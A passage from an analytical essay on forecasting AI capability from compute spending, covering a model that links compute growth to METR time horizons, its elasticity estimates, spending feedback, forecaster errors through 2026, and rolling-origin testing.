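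C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

In the second equation, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose that A and T have both grown from 1 to 100. Capability is 10,000 under both equations, and was the same under both at every earlier date. If compute then stays at 100 while A triples, capability rises to 30,000 under the first equation but stays at 10,000 under the second. A forecaster who tried every parameter value in the first equation would never find the second result. *GATE* acknowledges that trying a range of parameters cannot fully address structural flaws.

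The reply is strongest if the parameters come from outside the AI record, because that record can then be used to test the model. Douglas and Verstyuk took their elasticity from industry accounts, so they could see that it underpredicted the growth of benchmark scores. If they had fitted the elasticity to those scores, the fit would have hidden the error. But with 9 to 26 observations per measure, such a test can detect a growth rate that is wrong by a factor of three or four and will usually miss smaller errors.

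## Turning a spending path into a capability forecast

A forecaster with a projection of AI spending needs a rule for converting it into capability. In their 2025 paper on compute slowdowns, Whitfill and colleagues derive such a rule for METR's time horizon and apply it to OpenAI's spending plans. The resulting forecast is conditional on the assumed path of compute.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

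The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for research experiments. In the first equation, a better algorithm has the same effect as more training compute, and F can be any smooth function. The second equation is the Jones law with experimental compute as the only research input.

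Let γ be the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute when algorithms stay the same. Taking growth rates of the first equation gives:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth of A settles at λ / β times the growth of E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of this adjustment takes only months, because compute is growing so fast. They also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of total research compute, R, so that C, E and R all grow at the same rate. The equation becomes:

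growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ / β) × growth of R

Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth as long as γ and λ / β are constant. The argument for a constant γ comes from the record. OpenAI's research compute and time horizons both grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025, and the equation can hold in every year only if γ did not change. The forecast then needs just one ratio:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

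In the model, halving compute growth also halves horizon growth. Adding human researchers to the second equation changes this result only slightly. If labour supplies about two thirds of the research input and OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45%. Leaving out AI systems that do research matters more. The model treats compute as the only limit on new algorithms, so, as the paper acknowledges, it rules out an acceleration driven by these systems at fixed compute.

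### From growth rates to dates

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's spending on research compute for 2018–2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They converted dollars into arithmetic operations, which required some guesses about chips and prices. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's projections, as reported by The Information in September 2025. After that, they assumed growth would continue at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

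The model then gives 2033 as the date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability, while extending the old trend gives 2029. At 80% reliability, the model's date is seven years later than the trend's.

The delay is longer for the 80% horizon than for the 50% horizon because a model's 80% horizon is shorter, so it has further to grow when the slowdown begins. Suppose that horizon growth falls to a third of its old rate. A milestone that was two years away then takes six years, a delay of four, and one that was three and a half years away takes ten and a half, a delay of seven.

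### What supports the causal claim

Compute and time horizons both grew steadily, so we cannot tell from the historical series whether compute caused the growth in time horizons. The forecasting ratio is calculated as if compute caused all of it.

Comparisons between models of different sizes within a family, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 or Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, are better evidence. Models in each family differ in training compute but share nearly the same algorithms from the same date, which removes the effect of time. Developers also choose the sizes in advance, so a model does not receive more compute because it performed well.

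Whitfill and colleagues measured the Llama models' horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. They had 30 data points, some from the same model on different benchmarks. After they allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own average, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in the log of the horizon.

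The fit levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, which raised the R² to 0.949. This R² is less impressive than it looks, because larger models in a family nearly always perform better, and a straight line fits most smooth rising curves fairly well.

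The estimated γ is 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The forecast uses a ratio of about 1, because compute and horizons grew at almost the same rate in OpenAI's record. Training compute therefore accounts for less than half of the forecast effect. The remaining 0.55 comes from better algorithms, which the model assumes were produced by experimental compute. Comparing models with the same algorithms cannot test that assumption.

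| What drives algorithmic progress | Horizon growth if compute growth halves | Horizon growth if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute, as in the paper | 50% of the old rate | None |
| Time alone | 77% of the old rate | 55% of the old rate |

The forecast is also sensitive to a slight curve in the data. Whitfill and colleagues tried an equation in which γ falls as compute grows. It explained almost half of the variation that the straight line had not, raising R² to 0.972, and it increased the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. The delay grows because, with diminishing returns, each milestone needs more compute, and developers must add more of that compute after the slowdown has begun. Two families of models are too few to tell whether the curve is real.

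The same equations give an estimate of algorithmic progress:

growth of A = (growth of Y / γ) − growth of C

If the horizon grows 3.6 times a year and training compute grows 4.8 times, the natural logs of those rates are 1.28 and 1.57, and the log growth rate of A is 1.28 / 0.454 − 1.57 = 1.25, or about 3.5 times a year. The paper's own estimate is 1.265, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 3.61, or about 2 to 37 times a year. The upper end is so high because the calculation divides by γ, so a smaller γ gives a larger result. If γ were 0.25 instead of 0.454, the same growth rates would imply that algorithms improved about 35-fold each year.

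### If spending responds to capability

Whitfill and colleagues hold the spending path fixed, but OpenAI's projection is a business plan that depends on customers and investors continuing to pay. If horizons grew more slowly after 2028, OpenAI might not receive some of that money, and if they grew faster than expected, it could probably raise more.

A short calculation with invented numbers, which is not from the paper, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the best model has a horizon of 12 hours, that developers plan to double compute once a year, and that each doubling of compute doubles the horizon. Now let something unrelated to compute, such as good or bad luck with algorithms, add or remove half a doubling of the horizon every year. Investors adjust the next year's compute growth by 0.4 doublings for every doubling by which the horizon beats or misses the plan:

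compute doublings this year = 1 + 0.4 × (horizon doublings last year − 1)

| Luck with algorithms | Horizon after 5 years, spending fixed | Horizon after 5 years, spending responds |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 68 hours | 31 hours |
| None | 384 hours | 384 hours |
| Good | 2,170 hours | 4,710 hours |

The best case is 32 times the worst with fixed spending and about 150 times the worst with feedback. A forecast of what will actually happen therefore has too narrow a range if it holds spending fixed.

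The real response takes more than a year when it requires new data centres. A disappointing model in 2028 might not affect the supply of compute until 2030 or later, so feedback matters more for a forecast of 2033 than for one of 2027. The response may also be weaker after good results than after bad ones, since extra money cannot immediately produce more chips and power plants.

### The forecast and the record to late 2026

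OpenAI's spending on compute was still tripling each year in November 2026. This agrees with the projection, in which compute growth starts to slow around 2028, but nobody can yet check how a slowdown affects time horizons. So far, we can only check whether steady growth in compute has produced steady growth in time horizons.

It appears not to have done so. METR's estimated doubling time is shorter when the fit starts later. The table extends three versions of the trend from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to one month of work, or 167 hours.

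| Data used | Doubling time | One-month horizon at 50% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | Early 2028 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | Mid-2027 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |

On the two faster trends, the one-month horizon arrives before compute growth is expected to slow, so the four-year delay disappears and the slowdown affects only longer horizons. The starting point is also uncertain. METR puts the usual error in recent horizons at about a factor of two in either direction, which would move each date one doubling time earlier or later.

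Even forecasters who knew about the faster trend underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. Opus 4.6 reached half of that median within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. This one measurement is weak evidence, however, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, below the roughly 7 hours that the long-run trend implied for February.

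Later evidence is less direct, because METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam describes an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best models, converted from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the public ECI. That score is within the range Epoch AI's faster trend line gives for early December, and far above its slower line.

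Performance on real work is much lower. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports OpenAI data showing that the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon on this work would therefore be around two or three hours. OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, so the rise from 23% is hard to interpret. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes for Google's. A forecast that AI will reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks does not imply that it will complete a month of a researcher's work.

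### Whether compute explains the acceleration

If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, capability can accelerate only if compute growth accelerates similarly. Anthropic seems to be a counterexample, because METR was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the company's recent acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

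Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that such a speed-up from additional research labour rules out the strongest claims that compute limits progress. He still thinks a compute shortage could slow research later, and that some new algorithms may work only at larger scales. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

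Data on OpenAI's models present a similar puzzle. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 of these models predict text from the company's own codebase before any later training. Their loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in February 2026, it fell seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. Nothing suggests that the growth rate of OpenAI's compute had also risen sevenfold.

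The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the gains mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. If that is right, some of the gains came from spending in earlier years. The proportional rule has no delay between spending and capability, so it would attribute those gains to the wrong year's compute.

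The acceleration is also evidence that diminishing returns have not dominated so far. If γ has been falling, faster algorithmic progress has more than made up for it.

### Were errors about money and capability related?

If spending drives capability or capability attracts spending, a forecaster who underestimates spending is likely to underestimate capability too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The forecasts included his own and those of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events.

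| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours (Todd) | On track in October 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
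| Revenue of the leading developers, annualised | $225 billion (Todd) | Possibly too high |

Superforecasters erred in the same direction on benchmarks and revenue, whereas Todd underestimated the benchmarks and may have overestimated revenue. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. However, Todd cites an assessment that events overall have moved only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

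These cases give little evidence that misjudging the money caused the errors about capability. The delays in the funding loop also make this unlikely, since revenue that exceeded expectations in early 2026 could hardly have paid for the models that METR tested by April. Todd explains his benchmark errors by saying that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too little about how benchmark scores behave on a log scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

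The comparison also covers revenue and not spending on compute, which depends heavily on outside investors.

How accurate forecasters appear also depends on the period scored. Epoch AI scored a survey of predictions for 2025 and found the median forecasts mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Someone who stopped scoring at the end of 2025 could have concluded that forecasters were fairly well calibrated.

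### Testing a forecast from many starting dates

Rolling-origin testing reduces the influence of any single period. The forecaster picks a past date, called the origin, fits the model using only data up to that date, and compares its predictions with what happened next. They then move the origin forward and repeat the test. Lafond and colleagues used this method to hindcast manufacturing costs, and Epoch AI used it to test for an acceleration in capability.

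A short record allows few independent tests. Suppose a forecaster has 28 quarters of data and needs at least 12 to fit the model. The forecaster can then test one-year-ahead forecasts from 13 starting points, but neighbouring tests share three of their four quarters. If the errors come from independent quarterly shocks whose effects never fade, the 13 tests measure the average error about as precisely as 3.6 independent tests would.

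| Forecast length | Possible origins | Periods without overlap | Equivalent number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 year | 13 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 2 years | 9 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 years | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even four independent tests are weak evidence that one method is better than another. If two methods are equally good, one or the other will win all four with a probability of 1 in 8. Scoring more benchmarks adds little, because a single surprise, such as the arrival of reasoning models, affects most of them at once. Todd's 18 months are therefore closer to one test than to a separate test for each question.

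In 2020, Cotra published a report that projected the growth of compute and algorithms and calculated when they would reach the amount needed for general AI. Her results centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges her assumptions impressively accurate but her date about twenty years too late. Such forecasts are sensitive to growth rates. If effective compute grows twice as fast as expected, a gap projected to take 33 years to close takes about 17.

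The tests must also use the data that were available at the time, because nobody could have made a forecast from scores that were revised later. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days from 2024 on, and the revised set gave 89. Over two years, the shorter doubling time makes the predicted horizon almost three times as long.

Each test of a conditional forecast needs a spending path. Using the actual path isolates errors in the capability equation, but that path also contains new information about capability. In the worked example, a rolling-origin test would therefore favour the biased slope of 0.79, which wrongly predicts the effect of a compute cap.

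The main problem with testing Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is that their rule and a simple trend make the same predictions while compute grows steadily. A test can distinguish them only in a period when compute growth changes sharply, so adding more origins would not solve the problem. On OpenAI's projected path, the first such period begins around 2028.
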